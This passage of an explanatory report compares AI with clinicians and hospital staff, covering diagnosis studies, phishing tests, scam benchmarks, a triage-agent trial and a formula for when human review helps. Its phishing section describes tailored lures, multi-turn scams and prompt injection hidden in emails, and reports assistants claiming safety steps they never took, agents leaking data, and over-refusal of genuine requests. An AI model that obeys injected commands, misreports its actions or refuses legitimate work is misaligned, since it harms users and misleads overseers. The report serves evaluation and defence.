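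The study also measured diagnosis, which is only part of an emergency doctor's job. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions, because the participants gave second opinions and did not manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently a patient needs care and where the patient should go next, and they can send someone with chest pain to the right place without knowing the cause.

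The paper includes five other experiments on written cases, some with much larger gaps. On five cases about how to manage a patient, an early version called o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study. In the letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the gap can't be cleanly attributed to a better model, but calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered".

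A less famous result seems more relevant to safety. In another set of cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the first list of possible diagnoses included the ones a doctor must not miss. The lists from o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the results for physicians or the older GPT-4.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when the person using an LLM doesn't know, as a physician would, which facts matter. Each of the 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read a medical scenario and imagined being the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had an LLM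 to help, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

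Users left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion, because the models offered about two conditions on average and only a third of them were correct. A hospital that lets an AI take information directly from patients should expect both problems, although an autonomous refill tool would avoid the second because patients don't have to interpret its answer.

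### The age of the models, and newer tests

LLMs change so quickly that most published error rates describe products that few people still use.

| Study | Models | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Participants used them between August and October 2024, over two years ago |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview and o1, with GPT-4o for comparison | OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024 |
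| Wu and colleagues | 20 recent LLMs, including GPT-5.5, and four clinical tools | Main tests ran in May and June 2026, about six months ago |

Of the two older studies, the one by Brodeur and colleagues probably understates what AI can now do on written cases. The one by Bean and colleagues found a problem in the conversation between user and model. Better medical knowledge alone would not solve it, because the models already had far more knowledge than users got from them. Newer models may ask better questions, but testing that requires another trial with real people.

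Newer results on difficult diagnoses are even more favourable to AI. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). It diagnosed 83% of the cases, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). MAI-DxO also had to choose tests, and its choices had lower estimated costs than the physicians' (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that AI only does well when somebody else has collected the facts, although the evaluation was a simulation.

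AI looks less impressive in the routine care of complicated patients. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested recent models on successive phases of cancer care and recorded breaches of safety requirements and of "evidence faithfulness", which presumably means keeping to what the patient's record supports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna breached a safety requirement in 14% of treatment cases, compared with 20% for the older GPT-5.1, and in none of the side-effect cases, compared with 10%. But in follow-up care it breached evidence faithfulness in 42% of cases, compared with 35% for the older model. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a newer model is better at every part of a task.

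### Five ways AI fails

An attacker can make an AI fail, for instance by prompt injection, but AI also fails in ordinary use. Evaluators need to know how AI fails, because a safeguard against one kind of failure may not work against another.

#### Omission

One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, advised giving the next infusion slowly with other drugs to prevent a reaction, which was an error of commission. Its plan also left out the allergy specialist, at least in the abridged version that Wu and colleagues print. A physician reviewing the plan could see the infusion and reject it, but would have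 to think of the referral independently to notice that it was missing, because an incomplete answer can look as polished as a complete one.

#### Sensitivity to wording

Bean and colleagues describe two users who sent a model very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One user received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

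Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how common such differences are. They changed the tone of written cases, or swapped or removed the patient's gender, and asked physicians and LLMs whether the patient needed care. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the patient described the same symptoms in more emotional or colloquial language. Some rewordings may have accidentally changed the medical meaning, so they repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians had given the same answer to both versions. Averaged over all the rewordings, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate model on the original cases but lost only 1.3 points, so a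 hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone might get one of the less stable ones.

These were older models, but newer ones also have the problem. In NOHARM, every system scored lower on the variants with irrelevant changes, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose LLMs.

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. A widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, it recognised early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case but still advised waiting. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, note that the 51.6% comes from 64 versions of only four cases,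 and that the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in 25 of 25 when it could answer in its own words.

On the original four cases, however, free text did worse. Six newer models under-rated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% with free text. All the free-text answers that under-rated the urgency still recommended seeing someone the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign appeared. Whether such an answer is an error depends on how the patient would have reacted. When an AI acts alone, software that converts its prose into an order, or makes it pick from a menu, can introduce errors that a test of the prose would not detect.

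#### Missing context

In 16 of the 30 user conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied any more symptoms. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The ChatGPT Health study did not allow follow-up questions. Commenting on that study, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Advisory Board (2026) that people are meant to give the chatbot more context through such questions.

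AI can request more of the relevant information than physicians do. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a 2026 study by Ferber and colleagues in which AI agents and ten physicians worked through simulated emergency cases and had to request the information they wanted. The AI agents requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the physicians requested 38.3%. The AI agents also diagnosed more cases correctly, 87.8% against 78.1%. Both failed to request a large share of what they needed, and an AI that acts alone will proceed without it unless someone has programmed it to stop.

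#### Fabricated content

LLMs sometimes make things up. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described medical images that nobody had given them. They also cite studies in which models scored well on medical imaging tests without the images, presumably because the accompanying text contained enough clues. A high score does not prove that the model used the scan. An invented finding in a chart is worse than an obvious gap because the next clinician or AI has no reason to check it.

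#### A change in patients or equipment

A model can also become less accurate without changing. The classic example, which predates today's LLMs, is a statistical model from Epic, whose software holds the records of many US hospitals. The model scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, and Epic had developed it with data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 admissions at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documentation. Differences between the patients probably explain only part of this gap, because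 the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently.

Covid-19 provided a clearer case of change over time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that many more patients arrived with fevers unrelated to bacterial sepsis, and that the University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off in April 2020 after a surge of false alerts.

Equipment can have a similar effect. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that the models could identify which hospital an image came from. This helped their predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. But in three of five comparisons, the models did worse on images from hospitals not used in training. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines could remove such clues without knowing that the model relied on them. The equivalent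 for the levothyroxine tool would be a laboratory adopting a thyroid test with a different normal range.

### From written cases to live care

Test cases already contain much of the information that a clinician would normally have to gather. Fraile Navarro and colleagues observe that the ChatGPT Health cases gave exact durations of symptoms and numbers of inhaler uses, and that half of them included vital signs or laboratory values. Real patients rarely describe their symptoms so precisely. NOHARM is closer to practice because it began with real consultations, but Wu and colleagues added missing details to some of them so that the cases made sense on their own.

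High exam scores also do not reliably carry over to use by real people. Bean and colleagues selected questions from a medical licensing test that matched their ten scenarios. On some of those topics, the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but people using the same models succeeded less than 20% of the time. When LLMs played the patients instead, they named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Hospitals should be wary of safety evidence based on simulated patients, which developers like because they are cheap.

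Text also leaves out information. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. Physicians don't have these cues when they are compared with an AI on written cases, and an AI deployed in a clinic doesn't have them either.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes an AI that advised clinicians during live care in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. Of the harmful recommendations, 46.2% were unsuitable medicines and 31.6% left out an important possible diagnosis. Omissions made up a smaller share than in NOHARM, perhaps because the scoring was different, and perhaps also because prescribing is a larger part of the work in a primary care clinic than in a specialist's letter. Follow-up found no patients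 harmed by the recommendations.

This last finding suggests that tests can exaggerate danger as well as safety. Much of the potential harm in a written case never happens in practice, because a pharmacist queries the prescription or the patient comes back. Potential benefits can also fail to reach patients. A randomised trial in primary care found that an AI assistant improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health quoted by the Advisory Board, wants controlled trials before anyone lets chatbots make decisions that affect people's lives. Such trials are even more necessary for an AI that acts alone, because most evidence from live use comes from systems with a clinician between the AI and the patient.

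### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of AI and physicians tests both on the same cases. If a physician sees only the patients that the AI has passed on as too difficult, the physician's error rate will look worse because the cases are harder. Using the same cases also makes a small study more informative. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 published cases. o1-preview did better on 17, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they did equally well on 48. Only the 22 cases on which they differed help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Testing each model on a different set of patients would have made the result less certain, because one set might have been harder.

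Test cases should also resemble ordinary work, including patients who need no care. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the models they tested recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, which a test of only sick patients would have missed.

A fair comparison of reasoning gives physicians and AI the same information, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Brodeur and colleagues did this by giving both identical text. A hospital deciding whether to delegate also needs to know how each performs in normal working conditions, where the physician can telephone the patient and the AI may be able to search ten years of records in seconds. An AI that does better than physicians on identical text may do worse when they can also question the patient.

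Scorers should not know which decisions came from a person. In the emergency study, the two scorers could guess whether an AI or a human had written each list, but they answered "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists, so the blinding worked. Blinding is harder when the AI writes in a recognisable style. An LLM used as a grader may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that graders from Anthropic and Google still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks.

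The correct answers also must not come from one of the groups being compared. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority view of three physicians as correct. If they used the same three opinions to calculate the physicians' accuracy, as they appear to have done, at least two of the three were counted as right on every original case, and the physicians' average could not have fallen below 67%. GPT-4o had no such guaranteed minimum, so its slight lead on those cases is more impressive than it looks.

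Finally, the test has to use the product the hospital will run. Wu and colleagues got worse results when they typed cases by hand into clinical AI products than when they tested the same systems through a direct software connection, although they ran the two sets of tests at slightly different times.

A hospital considering the levothyroxine tool could meet most of these conditions with its own records. It could draw 1,000 past renewal requests at random, give the tool each record as it stood on the day of the request, and ask two clinicians to judge the tool's decision and the original physician's without knowing which was which. The clinicians would also need to see later blood tests, or they would miss whatever the physician and the tool had missed. The one remaining difference is that the original physician may have telephoned the patient before deciding, and the tool would not have the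 information from that call unless the hospital forgot to remove the physician's note about it.

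## Phishing as a direct comparison of people and AI agents

Phishing is an attempt to trick someone into opening a harmful link, revealing a password or handing over money or data, usually through an email disguised as a message from a colleague, supplier or employer. Hospitals have good reason to worry about it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite an IBM study that found phishing was the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%, and US government figures showing more than 725 large breaches of health data in 2023, covering over 133 million records.

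Phishing also makes it easier to compare people and AI fairly than most clinical decisions do. An AI agent is a system that can produce text and take actions, such as replying to an email or opening a link. A hospital that gives an agent a mailbox exposes it to the same messages as its staff, and an evaluator can check whether each did what the attacker wanted. The right answers are clear because the fake phishing emails are planted as tests. The evaluator also has to count genuine messages treated as attacks, since a recipient who trusted no messages would never fall for phishing but couldn't do the job.

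The existing evidence allows only an indirect comparison, because Ho and colleagues tested only people, while the recent studies tested only agents and used different messages.

### How often hospital staff click

Ho and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health in 2023, with data on 19,789 employees. About once a month, the security team sent each employee a fake phishing email, using ten different emails over the course of the experiment. Clicking the link counted as a failure. The team randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or tailored to the email they had received. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

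In the median campaign, 10% of employees clicked, but the rate depended heavily on the email. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, about 10% on one about building evacuation, and 31% on one about vacation policy. A security team's choice of email can therefore greatly change the measured failure rate, so comparing that rate with an AI's doesn't mean much unless the AI faces equally tempting messages.

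Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, 26% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. Given the click rates for the ten emails, about 65% would have clicked at least once if every employee had been equally likely to click on a given email. Some employees were evidently more susceptible than others, but the hospital could not have solved the problem by finding a few gullible people.

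Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group, and it made hardly any difference for the vacation email. One reason is that only people who clicked saw the training, so most employees received none in any given month. Another is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not help much either, since employees who had taken it recently were about as likely to click as those who had taken it long before.

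In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues reported an even higher rate: 53% of 819 staff at a large Norwegian hospital clicked on a fake email. The researchers had tried to reduce clicking by first showing some staff a questionnaire with a short message about the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. Of the 32 who saw the message, 14 clicked, compared with 22 of the 34 who answered the questionnaire without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

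These rates apply only to emails that reach the inbox. Both hospitals had to let the test emails through their filters, and the Norwegian filter had flagged the email as spam before the researchers arranged an exception. A real attack of the same quality might never have reached the staff. On the other hand, the rates include people who avoided the attack only because they never opened the email, and an agent that processes every message would not have that protection.

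### Single emails sent to AI agents

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested 15 AI models as inbox assistants. For each email, the model chose an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying or clicking the link. A phishing email counted as detected if the model reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. The model counted as complying if it chose to click or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

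Six of the models first received old phishing emails from public collections. They detected all of them and complied with none. Tan and colleagues then adapted new emails to each model's weaknesses. Before this adaptation, Qwen3.7-Plus, a Chinese model, detected 92% of the phishing emails and complied with 8%. Afterwards it detected none and complied with 83%, so a hospital that tested its agent only on old emails could miss such a weakness. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, still detected every phishing email after the adaptation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash detected all the emails adapted to it but only 64% of those adapted to Qwen, so preparing an attack against one model can also help against another. Each of these rates comes from only about a dozen phishing emails.

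The other nine models provide a better comparison because they all received the same seven batches of emails, which contained 82 phishing emails and 58 genuine ones in total. The table shows the combined results.

| Model | Phishing emails detected | Phishing emails complied with | Genuine emails reported as phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 0% | 17% |
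| Grok 4.6 | 99% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9% | 49% | 0% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 7% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen-Max | 6% | 79% | 0% |

Models differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is better than people at resisting phishing. GPT-5.6 complied with none of the phishing emails, while Qwen-Max complied with four in five. A hospital can't assume that a model is safe because a well-known company makes it. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5 mini, which was less resistant, and suppliers often prefer small models because they are cheaper to run.

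Some of the most resistant models raised many false alarms. GPT-5.6 reported about a third of the genuine emails as phishing. At that rate, a clinic that received 300 genuine emails a day would get about 100 false reports, some of them probably about referrals or test results. The test included only 58 genuine emails, so the true rate for similar messages could be anywhere from about 24% to 47%. These emails were also synthetic, and a clinic's real mail may be easier or harder to recognise. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised few false alarms and detected nearly all the phishing emails, but it still complied with six. It must sometimes have chosen a safe action, such as archiving the email, and also drafted an unsafe reply.

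Even a model that complies with none of 82 phishing emails could have a true failure rate of about 4%. The models only chose actions and drafted replies, so nobody knows how many of the failures other safeguards would have stopped.

### Longer deceptions

A phishing email may start a longer conversation. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested 11 models as personal assistants with simulated access to their owner's payments, contacts and saved passwords. Another AI played a scammer and messaged the assistant over many turns, for instance posing as a relative who needed money. The test had 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The scam succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

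Every model fell for some of the scams. In Chinese, the scams succeeded in between 16.9% of tasks, against GPT-6, and 84.3%, against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, the range was 38.8% to 94.4%, but He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in that language. Models that did well in one language sometimes did badly in the other. Scammers succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones. Hospitals whose patients speak several languages should test their agents in each of those languages.

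The assistants rarely checked what the scammers told them. Even the most diligent one verified fewer than a third of the claims it should have checked. In half of the tasks, it could have contacted the supposed relative and learned the truth. In the rest, nobody answered or an accomplice confirmed the story. Some assistants also reported safety steps they had not taken, such as calling the police. The conversation alone makes these assistants look more careful than they were, so it is important to check the log of actions too.

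He and colleagues also gave the models genuine requests from real contacts. The table shows some of the results for the Chinese tasks. The prompt injection column covers the same scams with direct commands to the AI added to the scammer's messages.

| Model | Scams that succeeded | Scams with prompt injection that succeeded | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested |
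| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with extra safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with extra safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training to resist scams | 38.8% | 51.3% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 resisted scams fairly well, but it also refused almost half of the genuine requests. Adding five safety rules to its instructions nearly eliminated successful scams but raised its refusals of genuine requests to more than half. The same rules worked better for GLM-5, which became much harder to deceive and still completed 90% of the genuine requests, usually after checking them first. Training also made Qwen3-8B much safer without making it useless, although it still fell for more than a third of the scams. Agents can therefore become harder to deceive and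 remain useful. However, the test included only 40 genuine requests in each language, and a personal assistant's work differs from a hospital's.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a live laboratory setting. They gave the agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

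A hospital receptionist might make the same mistake, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often the agents made it. They were looking for proof that such failures can happen, and they gave the agents much broader permissions than a sensible hospital would. The agents also resisted some of the attempts. Still, the disclosed medical details illustrate why hospitals should not rely on an agent's refusal of an obvious request. The agent recognised that the number was sensitive but still sent the email that contained it.

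### Prompt injection

Ordinary phishing works by making the recipient believe something false, whereas prompt injection can work without a believable story. A large language model receives its operator's instructions and the email it is reading as text in the same input. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat the email only as material to read. If an attacker has put a command in the email, the model may follow it.

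People have no exact equivalent of this weakness. If a patient wrote in a letter that a medical secretary should ignore the practice manager, the secretary would know that the instruction did not come from the manager. The secretary might still believe a letter from someone convincingly impersonating the manager, which is why people are vulnerable to phishing. An AI agent can be fooled by the impersonation and can also obey the instruction in the patient's letter. A hospital's agent would read a great deal of text from outsiders, including patients' messages, referral letters and attachments.

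He and colleagues found that an agent that resists deception does not necessarily resist prompt injection. Adding injected commands raised the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, but reduced it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. They suggest that Opus recognised the commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. Extra safety rules made GPT-5.4 almost immune to ordinary scams, but even with them it failed in 45% of tasks with injected commands. A hospital that had tested only for ordinary phishing would not have found this weakness.

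For most models, the average loss per task was lower with prompt injection, even when the attacks succeeded more often. He and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the injected commands disrupting the scammer's gradual increase in demands, so that the assistant either paid a small sum early or refused.

### AI that sorts reported emails

AI can also help defend a hospital against phishing. When employees report suspicious emails, security analysts have to decide which are dangerous, and most are not. Microsoft sells an agent that reads each reported email and decides whether it is malicious. The agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms without waiting for a person, and leaves the case open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. This is selective delegation, because the agent acts alone only on reports it considers harmless. Microsoft lists the phishing function as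 generally available, so hospitals can already buy it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's own trial of the agent, with 167 analysts from outside the company. Each analyst classified 25 emails from a set that Microsoft employees had reported. Fifty-two worked without AI, and 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The other 59 received the emails with those the agent judged malicious first, but did not know that an AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, of which only 11 were malicious, so Bono assigned false verdicts to some emails to see how analysts would react.

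Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, according to a calculation that assumes the agent makes no errors and nobody checks the reports it closes. If the agent is less accurate and more of the reports are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the emails that the agent had judged harmless, and the agent's explanations contributed much less.

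The false verdicts revealed automation bias. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Bono concludes that having analysts recheck emails the agent labels harmless has little benefit, because they will probably agree with it. But analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, so the cost of such catches is worth estimating.

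Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, close to the 12% in Microsoft's sample. Suppose also that the agent flags 80% of the malicious emails, and that 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. Bono considers this accuracy close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The agent then flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and closes the other 880 reports, 24 of them wrongly. In the trial, analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct warnings, so they would confirm about 84 of the 96.

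| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught, out of 120 | Reports that analysts read |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 95 | 1,000 |
| Agent closes harmless reports, analysts read the rest | 84 | 120 |
| Analysts read everything with the agent's verdicts | 97 | 1,000 |

Letting the agent close reports saves analysts almost nine-tenths of the reading but catches about 11 fewer malicious emails than analysts do alone. Bono found no statistically significant difference in the share caught, so the loss may be smaller or may not exist. If analysts read the 880 closed reports, they would catch about 13 more malicious emails but wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones, because they misjudged 14% of harmless emails even with the agent's help. The value of reading those reports depends on how much harm one missed email can do and what else the analysts could do with the time.

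The analysts were also new to the agent and saw only 25 emails each. After months of mostly correct verdicts, they might check less carefully, or learn which kinds of email the agent gets wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which algorithms assisted people and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changed with repeated use. A hospital that buys the agent should keep mixing known phishing emails into the reports and check whether anyone catches them.

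### Independent and shared weaknesses

Phishing illustrates how correlated failure differs from independent mistakes. Suppose a phishing email reaches 20 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one person does.

Now suppose 20 copies of one AI agent read the mail instead, and each lure has a 1% chance of fooling the agent. If the copies share exactly the same weakness, each lure fools all of them or none. An attacker who tries 100 independent lures has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

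| Outcome | 20 employees, 10% chance each | 20 copies of one agent, shared 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure from one lure | 88% | 1% |
| All 20 fail on one lure | Practically 0% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per lure | 2 | 0.2 |
| At least one failure from 100 lures | Practically 100% | 63% |

The agent does better on most of these measures, including the average, but the employees have the advantage of failing separately. If two of the 20 click, one of the other 18 may report the email in time for the security team to remove it from the remaining mailboxes. If the agent fails, the attacker gets into all 20 mailboxes at once, with no colleague left to notice, and can use the same lure against every other hospital that has the same agent.

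Both sets of assumptions are too simple. Employees share weaknesses too, as the vacation email showed. Copies of an agent may respond differently to the same email, because language models' answers are somewhat random and each copy may have different instructions or earlier messages. A hospital could reduce the shared weakness by using different models to read and check its mail, although some emails may still fool models from different companies.

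A more serious problem is that attackers can practise on their own copy of the model and send only the lures that work, whereas practising on a hospital's employees would risk alerting them. Qwen3.7-Plus's drop from 92% detection to zero shows how misleading a failure rate measured on ordinary phishing emails can be. A failure rate as low as 1% is also difficult to prove, because an evaluator would need about 300 varied attacks without a failure to be reasonably confident of it. Eighty-two attempts without a failure rule out only rates above about 4%, and at a 4% rate an attacker with 100 independent lures would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

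### From a mistake to a breach

An employee who clicks a phishing link usually has to enter a password or open a file before the attacker gains anything, and a second login check or security software may still stop the attack. The UC San Diego experiment counted only clicks, while compliance in the AI tests could mean clicking or sending the secret the attacker wanted, which is closer to a breach. The 10% for employees and the 79% for Qwen-Max therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Simulations also leave out parts of a real attack, such as a follow-up telephone call, and some of the defences.

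The damage then depends on the permissions of whoever was fooled. Microsoft's triage agent needs permission to read reported emails and security data and to manage alerts. An attacker who fooled it could get a genuine warning closed, but those permissions would not let the agent send out patient records or make a payment. The assistants that He and colleagues tested could do much more damage because they had access to saved passwords and money. Likewise, a phishing email that fools a system administrator is usually more dangerous than one that fools a volunteer. Limits on permissions only help if the software enforces them, and agents in health systems have sometimes exceeded theirs.

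The strongest models are probably already harder to fool with a single phishing email than hospital staff are. Three of them complied with none of 82 prepared attacks, whereas about 10% of employees clicked in a typical campaign and over half clicked on the Norwegian email. A hospital could check this cheaply by sending its staff and a candidate agent the same test emails, mixed with genuine ones. The evidence does not support giving an agent free use of a mailbox together with passwords, payments or patient records, because every model in the SEA tests fell for some of the longer deceptions, and many did worse when the attacker added prompt injection. The case is better for letting an agent close reports of suspicious emails, if its permissions are narrow and analysts regularly check a sample of the closed reports.

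## Whether a human reviewer makes an AI decision safer

A hospital can have a physician approve every renewal to catch its AI refill tool's mistakes. But the physician may also override correct decisions, and these wrongful overrides can outnumber the mistakes caught.

### The break-even point

The error rate after review depends on the AI's own error rate *a*, the share *c* of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share *w* of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils:

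*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if this is less than *a*, which means the reviewer has to fix more outputs than they spoil: *ac* > (1 − *a*)*w*. Solving for *a* gives

*a* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and makes 2% of its correct outputs wrong reduces total errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 10,000 decisions.

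| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 3.8% | 385 | 192 | 192 | 385 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The reviewer turns 2% of the AI's correct outputs into errors, so the error rate after review stays at about 2% or more however accurate the AI becomes. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would reduce errors only by changing fewer than about one correct output in 2,000 to a wrong one.

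The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *w* to *c*. A physician who approves everything unread has *c* = 0 and *w* = 0, and adds cost without changing the error rate. A reviewer can reduce errors without being better than the AI at the task. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a physician working alone would be wrong in 10%. If the physician, as reviewer, catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils 1% of its correct outputs (*w* = 0.01), the error rate falls to about 3.5%, lower than either would have alone.

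The formula counts all errors equally, which can be misleading. At an AI error rate of 2%, the reviewer in the table fixes 100 errors and creates 196. If the AI's errors are wrong doses and the physician's are unnecessary requests to come in for a blood test, most patients would be better off with the review. Review reduces total harm if the errors it fixes are, on average, at least about twice as harmful as the ones it creates. For the closed phishing reports in Microsoft's trial, they would have to be about nine times as harmful, since rechecking the reports would catch about 13 malicious emails and wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones. The reviewer's errors can also be the more harmful ones, as when clinicians dismiss correct warnings about a patient's kidneys.

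The formula also treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but both can change. A reviewer may become less attentive over the months. But a physician who sees five absurd thyroid results from one laboratory in a morning will probably stop approving renewals and call someone, so *c* may rise sharply just when many decisions go wrong together. Someone who monitors a weekly sample could notice the same pattern, but later.

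### The JAMA essay

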